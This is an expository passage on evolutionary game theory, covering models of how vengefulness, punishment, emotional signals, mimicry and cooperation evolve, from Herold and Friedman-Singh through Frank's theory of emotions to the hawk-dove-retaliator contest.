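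In each encounter, a proposer decides whether to do a responder a favor that lowers the proposer's own payoff. A *punisher* is a responder who will give up some payoff to hurt a proposer who refuses. As a hypothetical example, suppose each group has five responders, and proposers cooperate only if at least three responders are punishers. Cooperation raises a responder's payoff by 1, and punishing lowers it by 0.5.

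A punisher gains when exactly two of the other four responders are punishers, because its own presence then makes the group cooperative. It loses when there are fewer than two, because it has to keep punishing proposers who go on refusing. If punishers make up a share *p* of the population, their average advantage over materialists is

6*p*²(1 − *p*)² − 0.5[(1 − *p*)⁴ + 4*p*(1 − *p*)³]

The first term is the chance of tipping the group into cooperation, and the second is the expected loss from punishing. The total is negative when *p* is below a third and positive above that. Punishers therefore die out or take over, depending on how many there are at the start. They never do better than the materialists in their own group, but they are more likely to live in a cooperative group.

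Herold also considers *rewarders*, who give up some payoff to repay a favor. Rewarders lose payoff only when others cooperate, so they can invade a materialist population. If rewarding also lowers a responder's payoff by 0.5 and sways proposers as much as punishment does, rewarders in this example settle at about 54% of responders. Enough groups then cooperate for punishers to invade too. Herold proved that if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by a small enough amount, and a further technical condition holds, punishers eventually replace everyone else from any starting mix that includes all the types.

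Herold's model is one possible explanation of how vengefulness gets started when a little of it doesn't pay. Individual preferences are hidden in the model, but people still react to the mix of preferences within their group, and one punisher can change that mix enough to affect how others behave. In a very large group, a single person would almost never have this effect.

If the favor lowers the proposer's fitness more than it raises the responder's, a population of punishers forces people into exchanges that reduce total fitness.

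### When like meets like

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) kept preferences hidden and the population large but dropped random matching. People often deal with others like themselves, for instance because they are related or their families stay in the same area. Let σ be the probability that a rare mutant meets another of its kind. It is zero under random matching and one-half between siblings who inherit their type from the same parents.

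If the residents play *x* and a rare mutant plays *y*, the mutant's average fitness is

(1 − σ)π(*y* | *x*) + σπ(*y* | *y*).

The first term comes from meeting residents and the second from meeting fellow mutants. No mutant can beat the residents if their own strategy maximizes this expression. Alger and Weibull show that people will choose such a strategy if they put a weight of 1 − σ on their own payoff and σ on the payoff they would get if the other person acted as they do. They call someone with these preferences *homo moralis*, because the second consideration resembles Kant's rule of acting as one would want everybody to act. When σ = 0, such a person cares only about their own payoff, as a materialist does.

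In Alger's lake example, the stable type with σ = 0.5 fishes with an effort of about 3.64, less than the materialists' 4, and gets a fitness of about 16.53 instead of 16. When materialists are rare, they cannot exploit this restraint, because they still meet each other half the time and both overfish.

This partly moral type isn't vengeful. Suppose people in the trust game are equally likely to play either role, and everyone plans to trust and cooperate. Someone who plans to betray instead would average 1.5 against the others but only 0.5 against a copy of themselves. People with a moral weight above one-half therefore cooperate without any threat of revenge. A plan to take revenge would bring no benefit because the other person cannot see it. If both people followed such a plan, they would harm each other after every accidental betrayal.

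## Models in which preferences are seen imperfectly

People rarely know exactly what others want, but they usually know something. A trader may have heard that a customer once burned down the barn of someone who cheated him, or may notice that the customer has a temper. Theorists still often assume perfect knowledge. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), for example, cooperation evolves in every class of two-strategy game, but only because players know exactly how altruistic the others are.

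Models of partial knowledge come in two main kinds, and the difference between them matters a great deal. In some, players see each other's types exactly, but only some of the time. In others, players always get an impression of each other's types, but it may be wrong.

### Seeing others exactly, but only sometimes

In their 2007 paper, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied the cases between full visibility and none. Each player sees the other's type with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. For outcomes in which everyone plays one definite action, most of their conclusions still hold close to either extreme. Such an outcome, if stable, must be efficient when *p* is near 1 and a Nash equilibrium of the material game when *p* is near 0.

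Wasteful outcomes are the exception. When types are completely hidden, every strict equilibrium is stable, even if everyone would be better off doing something else. Some of these wasteful equilibria become unstable if there is any chance that players will recognize each other's types.

Suppose that helping someone costs the helper 1 and gives the other person 3. Nobody helps, so everyone gets 0. This is a strict equilibrium, because anyone who started helping would lose by it, but everyone would get 2 if they all helped. Now a few mutants arrive who help only when they recognize another mutant. They treat everyone else as everyone else does, so they lose nothing in those encounters. When two mutants meet, each helps with probability *p*, and each gets on average

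3*p* − *p* = 2*p*.

At *p* = 0.01 this is only 0.02, but the rest of the population gets 0.

These mutants succeed at such low visibility because the recipient of help gains more than the helper loses, even when only one of them helps. Mutants who need to coordinate have a harder time. In the earlier game, where players got 2 each for matching on B and 1 each for matching on A, mutants who switch to B when they recognize each other get nothing if only one of them notices. They average 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)² against each other, so they do better than the A-players, who get 1, only if *p* is above two-thirds.

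Hostility to outsiders can preserve almost any outcome when *p* is near 1, but it loses this ability as *p* falls. Herold and Kuzmics report that only Nash equilibria can last when *p* is near 0, and that the change between these extremes is gradual in some games and sudden in others.

Small biases can be advantageous even at low visibility. In Alger's lake example, a weight of −0.1 on the other's fitness directly lowered the spiteful player's fitness by about 0.011 but raised it by about 0.054 through the other player's response. If the other player sees the spite only a fraction *p* of the time, the gain shrinks to roughly 0.054*p*, so this much spite is advantageous when *p* is above about 0.2. Half as much spite is advantageous when *p* is above about 0.1. Some bias therefore survives at any positive *p*, but preferences get closer to self-interest as *p* falls.

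Heifetz and colleagues note that their general method can be adapted to imperfectly observed preferences. According to Friedman and Singh, however, that extension assumes locally unique equilibria, which their trust game lacks. A small amount of vengefulness also deters nobody in that game, so the argument from small biases doesn't help avengers.

### When recognition can be mistaken

In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, players sometimes fail to see an opponent's type, but they never mistake one type for another. In a working paper, *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (2015), Oliver Pardo traced to this assumption the result that strict equilibria can be unstable at low visibility. The published version, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), proves that all strict equilibria are stable when the signal about the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, however often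 players receive it.

The helping example illustrates why. Suppose that only a fraction *r* of the people who look like mutants are mutants. With each act of help, a mutant loses 1 and other mutants gain 3*r* on average, because the rest of the help goes to ordinary people. Mutants therefore gain overall only if *r* is more than a third. If signals arrive more often, mutants help more often, but they still lose each time if *r* is below a third.

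Rare mutants may be hard to recognize even when observers are quite accurate. If one person in a thousand is a mutant and observers misjudge 1% of people of either kind, only about 9% of those who look like mutants are mutants.

Recognition can also be a matter of degree. In Kroumi's (2026) model, from *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, cooperators are less likely to help individuals who resemble them less. Sharper discrimination lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for selection to favor cooperation. Because individuals in the model inherit strategies rather than preferences and cannot take revenge, it shows that accurate recognition helps cooperation evolve but does not test whether it does the same for vengefulness.

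### A lasting mix of avengers and materialists

Friedman and Singh add mistaken impressions to the trust game. Their example uses the same numbers as the hidden version in the previous section (*c* = 0.5, *v* = 2 and 5% errors of action), but partners now also get an impression of each first mover, which is wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose partners act on these impressions, cooperating with people who look vengeful and betraying people who look harmless. Avengers then do best to trust, and materialists do best to opt out. An avenger who trusts still faces a 14% chance of betrayal. In 9.5% of cases the partner mistakes the avenger for a harmless person and betrays on purpose, and in 4.5% the partner judges correctly but betrays by accident. The avenger's average fitness is

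0.95 × (0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 3) = 0.418.

Materialists trust only by accident, and partners usually betray them when they do:

0.05 × (0.14 × 1 − 0.86 × 1) = −0.036.

Avengers therefore become more common. Because materialists seldom trust, trusting is a sign of vengefulness. Once avengers make up more than 13.6% of first movers, this sign is strong enough that partners would do better to cooperate even with trusting people who look harmless. But if partners cooperated with everyone, materialists would start to trust too, and trusting would no longer be a useful sign. When avengers make up between 13.6% and 75% of first movers, some materialists trust and some partners ignore their impressions. Materialists break even in this range and avengers earn more, so avengers keep spreading.

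When avengers make up more than 75% of the population, more than a quarter of the people who look harmless are avengers, so partners do best by cooperating with everyone. Materialists then earn 0.855 and avengers 0.760, as they did when preferences were hidden and partners cooperated, so the share of avengers falls.

This reversal makes a lasting mix possible. When exactly 75% of first movers are avengers, partners do equally well by cooperating with harmless-looking people or betraying them, so some can cooperate while others betray. If about 8% of partners betray harmless-looking people, both types of first mover have a fitness of about 0.73, because most of the victims are materialists, and their losses offset what avengers lose by taking revenge. If avengers became more common, partners would stop betraying people on purpose, and the share of materialists would grow. If avengers became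 rarer, more partners would betray harmless-looking people, which would raise the share of avengers again.

Impressions are essential to this result. In a 2006 draft of their paper, Friedman and Singh note that partners need some direct perception of a first mover's type, beyond what they can infer from the decision to trust.

Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population would return to the mix after a disturbance. In their simulations, populations that started near the mix seemed to converge to it "in time average", so they may have kept swinging around it.

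### How vengeful the avengers become

The example fixed both the avengers' temper and the error rate. In the full model, these adjust to each other. Very vengeful people are easier to recognize than mildly vengeful ones, so Friedman and Singh let the chance of misreading an avenger fall as *v* rises:

*A*(*v*) = 0.5 exp(−*kv*²)

*k* measures how sharp people's perception is. When *v* is close to zero, an impression is no more accurate than a coin toss. With *k* = 0.3, an avenger is mistaken for harmless 37% of the time if *v* = 1, 15% of the time if *v* = 2 and 3% of the time if *v* = 3.

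Becoming more vengeful has two opposed effects. More partners recognize the avenger and cooperate, but each remaining betrayal leads to costlier revenge. If a fraction *q* of partners act on their impressions and everyone makes 5% errors of action, an avenger's fitness is

0.95 × [1 − (2 + *v*)(0.05 + 0.9*q* × *A*(*v*))].

The factor 2 + *v* is how much worse off betrayal leaves the avenger than cooperation would, and the factor after it is the chance of betrayal. Raising *v* increases the first factor and reduces the second. In the lasting mix, the two effects balance, and materialists must also do as well as avengers. Friedman and Singh show that both conditions hold when

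2 exp(*kv*²) = 2 + 2*kv*² + *kv*³.

Solving their equations with *c* = 0.5 and 5% errors of action gives the following results.

| Sharpness of perception, *k* | Vengefulness, *v* | Avengers who look harmless | Avengers among first movers | Fitness of both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 7% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 14% | 66% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 19% | 71% | 0.75 |

Sharper perception lowers the equilibrium level of vengefulness. When people judge character badly, avengers have to be very vengeful to stand out. As judgment improves, moderate vengefulness becomes noticeable enough, and anything stronger mainly increases what avengers lose by taking revenge. Yet partners misread avengers more often as perception sharpens, because milder avengers are harder to tell from materialists.

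The payoff an avenger gives up to inflict each unit of harm affects how many avengers there are, but not how vengeful they are. If they must give up more, each avenger does less damage to a traitor, so it takes more avengers to deter betrayal.

These results depend on extreme vengefulness being almost unmistakable. When Friedman and Singh tried a function in which the chance of misreading an avenger fell much more slowly as *v* rose, the lasting mix disappeared. They tentatively suggest that extra vengefulness then does too little to make avengers easier to recognize.

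The balance also protects avengers only against small changes in temper. With *k* = 0.3, the formula gives a much milder avenger (*v* = 0.6) a fitness of about 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the established type, even though partners would misread the milder one 45% of the time. This matters less if temper evolves gradually, as Friedman and Singh assume, but a sudden influx of much milder avengers could upset the balance.

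These models also hold fixed how accurately players perceive each other's preferences, although selection should act on that too. Partners who judged character better would gain, and so would materialists who managed to look vengeful. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, the abilities to see through others and to deceive them evolve together with preferences, and players observe each other's preferences only when deception fails.

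### Why vengefulness needs a critical mass

A population with no avengers is also an equilibrium in Friedman and Singh's model, however much revenge hurts the avenger and whatever the error rates or the sharpness of perception. In the example with 10% errors of perception, if 3% of first movers are avengers, only about 22% of the people who look vengeful really are, because there are so many materialists to misread. Cooperation is worthwhile for partners only if that figure is at least 25%, so they betray everyone. Both types try to opt out, but avengers lose more than materialists when they trust by accident, so vengefulness dies out.

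Above 3.6%, a vengeful look is reliable enough for partners to act on it. Between 0.2% and 3.6%, the outcome depends on how partners interpret trust. If they think only avengers would trust them on purpose, they cooperate with people who trust them and look vengeful. Trusting then benefits avengers, and they spread. If partners think people trust them only by accident, they betray everyone, and avengers die out.

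Vengefulness also has to rise past *c* in the first place, a difficulty Friedman and Singh call the threshold problem. Errors of perception lower the threshold a little, because partners sometimes overestimate the vengefulness of a person just below it. In the 2006 draft, fitness starts to rise with vengefulness at around *c* − σ, where σ is the typical size of the error. With *c* = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, selection would favor greater vengefulness above about 0.4 and push it toward zero below that.

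Friedman and Singh suggest that vengefulness might grow the rest of the way to a level that deters betrayal in small groups, where people expect to meet again. Suppose a traitor would lose 0.6 in future dealings with the victim. Betrayal then gains the traitor only 0.4 more than cooperation does, instead of 1. To deter it, revenge has to take away only slightly more than 0.4, so a *v* just above 0.2 is enough. Once vengefulness had grown in such groups, it could begin to deter betrayal among strangers.

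The problem of critical mass also arises when everyone's type is visible. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated AI agents that followed short written principles, which potential trading partners could read. The agents had to trade to produce anything. They could then share their output with humans or use it to expand, and those that expanded more left more copies. Agents that simply shared soon lost out to selfish ones. Agents that also refused to trade with non-sharers sustained sharing for longer, but it eventually collapsed. A possible reason, from Chassang's mathematical analysis, is that strict enforcers do very badly in a minority, because they give output away while cutting themselves off from most trading partners.

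Chassang then tried agents that shared and excluded others only when enough of the population was like them. These agents sustained the highest level of sharing, and for the longest time, of any type in the simulations. An avenger in the trust game could similarly avoid losses by taking revenge only when avengers were common. But it would behave like a materialist while it was rare, so it would have no advantage to help it become common.

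### When visible commitment attracts exploitation

Visibility helps avengers because selfish people treat them better once they recognize them, but people who visibly commit to cooperating may get worse treatment. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, modeled people who play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other person does. Nobody can see these preferences, but anyone can choose an AI agent that cannot defect, and the other player sees this choice with probability ρ. Conditional cooperators use such agents to win each other's cooperation, but selfish people take advantage of those who do.

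In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, but this doesn't add to their fitness. As long as ρ, the probability that a player sees the other's choice of agent, is above a third, some conditional cooperators choose the restricted agent whenever they make up more than 1/(6ρ) of the population. Exploitation then reduces their share toward that level. From 40%, their share falls to about 17% if everyone sees the choice of agent, but only to about 33% if each player sees it half the time. Better visibility makes the commitment more attractive, so conditional cooperators keep making it, and being exploited, for longer.

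The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is able to defect. In one equilibrium, everyone then uses the restricted agent, even selfish people, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types have the same fitness in this equilibrium, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. Other equilibria still favor selfish people.

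## Emotional signals, and mimics who fake them

The models so far assume that people can perceive each other's preferences but don't explain how. The economist Robert Frank proposed that they do it through emotions, which commit people to acts that will later go against their interest and also show in the face and voice. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives blushing as an example. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But when a deal depends on trust, being known as a blusher helps, because others can believe what you say when you don't blush.

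### How guilt and anger bind people

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes the theory, which Frank developed in a 1988 book. In this theory, emotions make people's promises and threats credible by overriding cool calculation. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when they would do better to let the matter drop.

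Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could exaggerate the cost of food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. They can go ahead if each can see that the other would feel too guilty to cheat. They can also go ahead if each can see that the other would take furious revenge for any cheating, even if it meant losing the business.

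People might also stay honest simply to protect their reputations, which raises the question of why emotions would have evolved for this purpose. According to Collins, Frank answers that evolution modifies what already exists. People may have long preferred immediate rewards, perhaps because this was useful in other parts of life, and guilt may have been an easier way to correct that preference than perfect foresight. Collins thinks Frank underestimates the role of calculation, since people do adjust their honesty to the chance of getting caught.

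### Why honest and dishonest people coexist

In Frank's model, cooperators are always honest, even when honesty leaves them worse off, while defectors cheat whenever they can get away with it. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other, and they would die out. Real signs of character are harder to read, and investigating a potential partner takes time and effort.

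An example with made-up numbers shows how this cost keeps both types in the population. Two cooperators who work together get 5 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector cheats a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets nothing. A cooperator who gives up 1 to check people's characters can find another cooperator and end up with 4. A cooperator who works with the first person to come along gets, on average, 5 times the share of cooperators in the population, so checking is worthwhile only if that share is below 80%.

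| Share of cooperators | Do cooperators check? | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | No | 4.5 | 6.4 |

When cooperators make up less than 80% of the population, they check for defectors, avoid them, and become more common. Above 80%, they stop checking and defectors become more common, so the population stays near 80% cooperators. If checking reduced a cooperator's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the population would stay near 60% cooperators, which fits Frank's conclusion that a society has more defectors when character is harder to detect.

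The example assumes that finding a cooperator always costs the same. If the cost rose above 4 when cooperators were very rare, they would do worse than defectors and die out. Honest and dishonest people can also show the same signs of character. When honest people are rare, many who look honest are not, so cooperators would have to check much more carefully. Similarly, harmless people who looked vengeful could outnumber rare avengers.

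Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, note that Frank's 1987 paper formally models only an altruistic trait and discusses vengefulness informally. His argument applies only partly to revenge, because the two traits pay off in different ways. Honest people gain by finding each other, so they have a reason to check one another's signals. Avengers gain only if potential cheats recognize them, so the cheats have to do the checking.

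### Whether emotions can solve a prisoner's dilemma

Frank argued that emotions can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Ross and Dumouchel object in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) that emotions can commit people only in easier situations such as assurance games. In an assurance game, cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates, so each player only needs to be confident that the other will.

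Ross and Dumouchel interpret Frank's theory as a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", in which people stick to a cooperative disposition even when defecting would give them more. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that games allowing this are mathematically inconsistent. If the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, a player who turns down the highest available payoff contradicts the description of the game.

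Much of this difficulty disappears once we separate preferences from fitness. The fitness payoffs in the restaurant-style example above form a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating a cooperator brings 7 instead of 5. Now suppose that guilt takes away 3 units of satisfaction from anyone who cheats a cooperator. Cheating a cooperator is then worth only 4 to them, so they prefer to cooperate with one, but they still prefer to defect against a defector. The preferences of two such people form an assurance game. Whether guilt survives still depends on the fitness payoffs, so the two need a way to recognize each other.

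Ross and Dumouchel also think Frank identified something real. They see emotions as social signals that follow cultural conventions, rather than as inner states, and think these signals help people settle which game they are playing. This account explains honesty better than revenge. Two partners who each want to cooperate if the other does can use a signal to coordinate. But once a thief has eaten the sheep, an owner who cares only about material payoffs does best to do nothing, whatever anyone else expects. A signal of anger therefore makes the owner's threat credible only if it shows that the owner will want revenge after a theft.

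### Why mimics do better than avengers

Samuelson's concern that people might seem more committed than they are applies to revenge. A *mimic* looks vengeful but never takes revenge. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* quotes a later passage by Samuelson and Arthur Robson: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". They argued that a complete theory has to explain how preferences, signals of those preferences and reactions to the signals all evolve.

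In the trust game with the same numbers as before, a mimic gains a lot if partners cooperate with anyone who looks vengeful.

| First mover | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Mimic | 0.855 |
| Real avenger | 0.760 |
| Obvious materialist | −0.045 |

The mimic gets the same cooperation as the real avenger but avoids the losses from taking revenge after accidental betrayals. Friedman and Singh call such gains "irresistible, evolutionarily speaking".

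Under the replicator dynamics, the share of perfect mimics among people who look vengeful would grow from 1% to 75% in about 60 units of time. Above 75%, looking vengeful would no longer deter betrayal, because too few of the people who look vengeful would take revenge.

Friedman and Singh compare the mimic to the Viceroy butterfly. Monarch butterflies taste bad because they feed on toxic milkweed, so birds learn to avoid butterflies with their markings. The Viceroy has nearly identical markings and, in this account, gets the same protection without the toxic diet. But once Viceroys are common, hungry birds gain by tasting the butterflies and spitting out the bad ones. Both species can persist if Monarchs survive being tasted.

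A partner in the trust game could betray people who look vengeful to find out which of them are bluffing. When a partner tests a real avenger, the avenger loses 3 and the partner ends up with −2, so partners have reason to test only when mimics are common.

Friedman and Singh also consider two other outcomes for the butterflies. Monarchs might migrate ahead of the Viceroys, or Viceroys might become unpalatable too. They judge the field evidence on all three inconclusive.

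### Signals that are hard to fake

Frank answers the problem of mimics by arguing that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to copy, he argues, people would stop treating them as signals, and copying them would bring no benefit. Collins is not fully convinced, because faking an emotion seems easy and many psychopaths look trustworthy. Perhaps fakers gain little because others eventually find them out, but then reputation matters more than facial expression.

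In the trust game, partners do best to respect a vengeful look even when nearly three-quarters of the people who have it are bluffing. So fakers could be common even though people still respond to angry faces.

On the other hand, a signal can work even if it can sometimes be faked. Suppose partners always recognize real avengers, and a mimic who fails to fool a partner realizes this and tries to opt out. Even if pretending doesn't lower the mimic's payoff, it has to fool about 89% of partners to do as well as an avenger, because it gets only 0.095 more than an avenger when it succeeds and 0.805 less when it fails. Mimics don't need to fool as many partners if partners also often misread real avengers.

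A small disadvantage can also be enough to stop perfect mimics. If faking anger lowers their payoff by 0.1 more per encounter than showing real anger lowers an avenger's, avengers do slightly better. A materialist who could not become an avenger would still gain from faking, since a convincing look is worth 0.90 per encounter. Some people would therefore keep faking for a while, but selection would gradually make them rarer.

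Friedman and Singh suggest that a person might signal toughness by getting tattoos that would be too painful for someone less tough. This works only if avengers can bear the tattoos more easily than materialists can. A convincing look is worth 0.90 to both types, so a tattoo that hurts them equally does not separate them. Tolerance of pain also doesn't prove that someone is ready to take revenge, unless the two traits tend to go together. Friedman and Singh also note that a signaling game can settle into a state where nobody can tell the types apart.

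### Paying to find out who is vengeful

Potential victims of a bluff can also seek information beyond the signal, for example by asking people who have dealt with the person before. According to Friedman and Singh, a paper by Werner Güth, Hartmut Kliemt and Bezalel Peleg mainly concerns the cost of observing someone's true preferences, though for a friendly trait rather than for vengefulness. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* reports that Gauer and Kuzmics later modeled players who can make an effort to learn each other's preferences.

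To see what this would mean for revenge, suppose that farmers graze their sheep on an open hill, where they can't avoid trusting their neighbors. The payoffs are those of the trust game, without accidents. A neighbor who leaves the sheep alone gets 1, and one who steals gets 2, but an avenger with *v* = 2 then takes away 4. For 0.2, a neighbor can find out for certain whether a farmer is vengeful, and then steal only from materialists. If *x* is the share of avengers, the neighbor's choices bring:

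| Neighbor's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Steal from everyone | 2 − 4*x* |
| Leave everyone alone | 1 |
| Pay to find out, then steal only from materialists | 1.8 − *x* |

Paying to learn a farmer's type is a neighbor's best choice when between about 7% and 80% of farmers are avengers. In that range, avengers get 1 and materialists get −1, so avengers spread. Above 80%, neighbors leave everyone alone without checking, and the two types do equally well. If we add a few accidental thefts, materialists do slightly better above 80%, which brings the share of avengers back toward that level.

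This solution resembles Frank's mix of honest and dishonest people, but it is harder to reach when few farmers are vengeful. When fewer than 7% are, neighbors have no reason to pay for information, so they steal from everyone, and avengers lose more than materialists. Cheaper information widens the range in which neighbors buy it at both ends. If it costs only 0.05, they buy it when avengers make up anywhere from about 2% to 95% of farmers.

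Spending resources on detection defeats mimics only if it reveals what people would do, rather than giving a closer look at the same faked signals. If neighbors rely on gossip, for instance, a mimic might spread false stories about past acts of revenge.

### Groups that punish fakers

Friedman and Singh doubt that unstructured dealings in a large population can solve the mimicry problem, so they look at small groups. Members deal with each other often and gossip, so they soon learn who is bluffing. The harder problem is how members treat outsiders. Suppose outsiders can't judge individuals well but recognize which group a person belongs to and know its reputation. Each member then gains from the group's reputation for revenge, and gains even more if others take the revenge and bear the losses.

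In the model, a group prevents this by lowering the status of members who depart from a norm for how vengeful they should be. Lower status means worse access to things such as marriage partners, home sites and fishing spots. The loss is

(*v* − *n*)² / 2*t*

in which *v* is the member's vengefulness, *n* is the norm and *t* is the group's tolerance. With a norm of 3 and a tolerance of 1, a member who suffers a betrayal by an outsider faces these further losses:

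| Member's vengefulness | Cost of revenge | Loss of status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

A mimic inside the group, who takes no revenge, now does worst. The best level of vengefulness is 2, or *n* − *t* in general. Groups therefore have to encourage more vengefulness than they want their members to show.

Someone has to punish the fakers, so this moves the puzzle from individuals to the group. Friedman and Singh argue that punishing members by lowering their status does little net harm to the group, since what one member loses another gains. They also cite political scientist Elinor Ostrom's example of villages in Nepal that "jail" cows found grazing in the wrong place. The village gets the cow's milk until the owner pays a fine, so the other villagers benefit from enforcing the rule.

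For this to work, members have to learn how each of them treated outsiders, and outsiders have to recognize the group. Mimics can try to look like members instead of angry. Friedman and Singh give the example of Indian villages, where higher castes used rules about dress and decoration to stop lower castes from copying them. Such rules are harder to enforce in cities, where mimicry is more common. A group can also punish outsiders who imitate its members, but its members again lose something by doing so.

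The norm must also stay in force, which is why Friedman and Singh compare it to a trellis rather than to scaffolding. Without the norm, members would gradually become less vengeful toward outsiders, and the group's reputation would suffer.

### When the ability to deceive evolves

In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, individuals inherit both a preference type and a level of cunning. Greater cunning lowers fitness, perhaps because a larger brain uses more energy or learning to deceive takes time away from other skills. When two people meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the two are equally cunning, they see each other's preferences exactly.

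Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be stable only if deception costs enough compared with what it brings. Let *g* be the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Let *k* be the fitness cost of a given level of cunning, and *q* the chance that someone at that level deceives a person with the lowest level. Cooperation is stable if, at every higher level of cunning,

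*g* ≤ *k*/*q*.

The right-hand side is the payoff a deceiver gives up per successful deception. In the earlier example, two cooperators got 5 each and a defector who cheated a cooperator got 7, so *g* = 2. If becoming more cunning lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and brings a 20% chance of deceiving someone, the deceiver gives up 2.5 per success and averages 4.9, less than the 5 that cooperators get. If the chance is 40%, the deceiver gives up only 1.25 per success and averages 5.3, so cooperation is no longer stable.

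When the condition holds, everyone cooperates and nobody devotes any resources to cunning. The prisoner's dilemma has no stable state if the condition fails, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might cycle forever between naive cooperation and periods in which people with different levels of cunning exploit each other.

Cunning can persist in a contest such as rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a cunning player always beats a naive one. If being cunning lowers a player's payoff by 1 and 90% of the population is cunning, both types average −0.9. Naive players usually lose, while cunning players give up 1 for an advantage they seldom get to use. If everyone were naive, they would average 0.

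Like avengers, people in the stable cooperative population punish anyone they recognize as unwilling to cooperate. But in a prisoner's dilemma they punish by defecting, which is also the best material reply to a defector, so they don't have to bear a loss after the harm is done. Heller and Mohlin's proof that stable outcomes must be efficient also assumes that no two outcomes tie, and sequential games such as the trust game usually contain ties.

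The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how reliably people see each other's preferences when nobody deceives them. If they fail even rarely, cooperation is unstable, however much deception lowers a player's fitness. A defector then doesn't need to deceive anyone, because some partners will cooperate without knowing whom they are facing.

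## The retaliator strategy in animal contests

In the trust game, avengers benefit from what other people expect them to do. Biologists have modeled a simpler kind of retaliation in animal fights, in which an animal fights back when attacked but its opponent does not predict this. Each animal inherits a fixed rule of behavior instead of preferences.

### Hawks, doves and retaliators

In the hawk-dove contest, two animals compete for a prize, such as a territory, that adds *V* to the winner's fitness. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its fitness by *C*. A dove only displays, for instance by posturing or calling, and flees if the other animal attacks. When two hawks or two doves meet, each wins half the time.

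A retaliator displays like a dove unless the other animal attacks, and then it fights like a hawk. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, the average payoffs are:

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

An animal in a fight is equally likely to gain 2 units of fitness or lose 4, for an average of −1. Fleeing would bring 0, so a retaliator gives up fitness by fighting back, as an avenger does by taking revenge.

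In a population of retaliators, everyone gets a payoff of 1. A rare hawk gets −1, because nearly every animal it attacks fights back. The retaliators lose as much in these fights, but each rarely meets a hawk, so their average stays close to 1 and hawks die out.

A rare dove among retaliators, however, also gets 1. Doves and retaliators both get 1 against a dove, so the second part of the ESS test doesn't separate them either. Retaliation is therefore neutrally stable but not an ESS.

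### How doves let hawks in

As long as there are no hawks, doves and retaliators behave identically, and their shares can drift by chance. If doves make up a share *d* of the population, a rare hawk averages

2*d* − (1 − *d*) = 3*d* − 1.

The others get 1, so hawks can invade once doves exceed two-thirds of the population. The general threshold is *C*/(*V* + *C*), which rises as fights become more dangerous. If an injury lowered the payoff by 18 instead of 4, doves would have to exceed 90%.

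After such an invasion, retaliators do not recover in this game. Doves flee from hawks and get 0, while retaliators fight them and get −1, so retaliators die out. The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both average 0.5 and a retaliator that reappeared would average 0.

Hawks can also push the population toward this threshold before they are able to invade. Suppose mutation keeps hawks at 1% of the population. Doves then average 0.01 more than retaliators, which is enough under the replicator dynamics to raise them from 1% of the non-hawks to two-thirds in about 530 units of time. (People who pay to punish overuse of a shared resource can give way to plain cooperators in a similar way.)

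### The computer contests of 1973

The hawk-dove-retaliator game simplifies a model that Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Biologists usually explained this restraint by saying that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce such elaborate restraint, so they looked for an advantage to the individual.

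In the simulated contests, two animals took turns to fight harmlessly, use dangerous weapons or retreat. Each dangerous act had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreated. An animal gained 60 points for winning, and lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. Uninjured animals also got up to 20 points for the time and energy they saved in a short contest. The animals had no memory of earlier contests.

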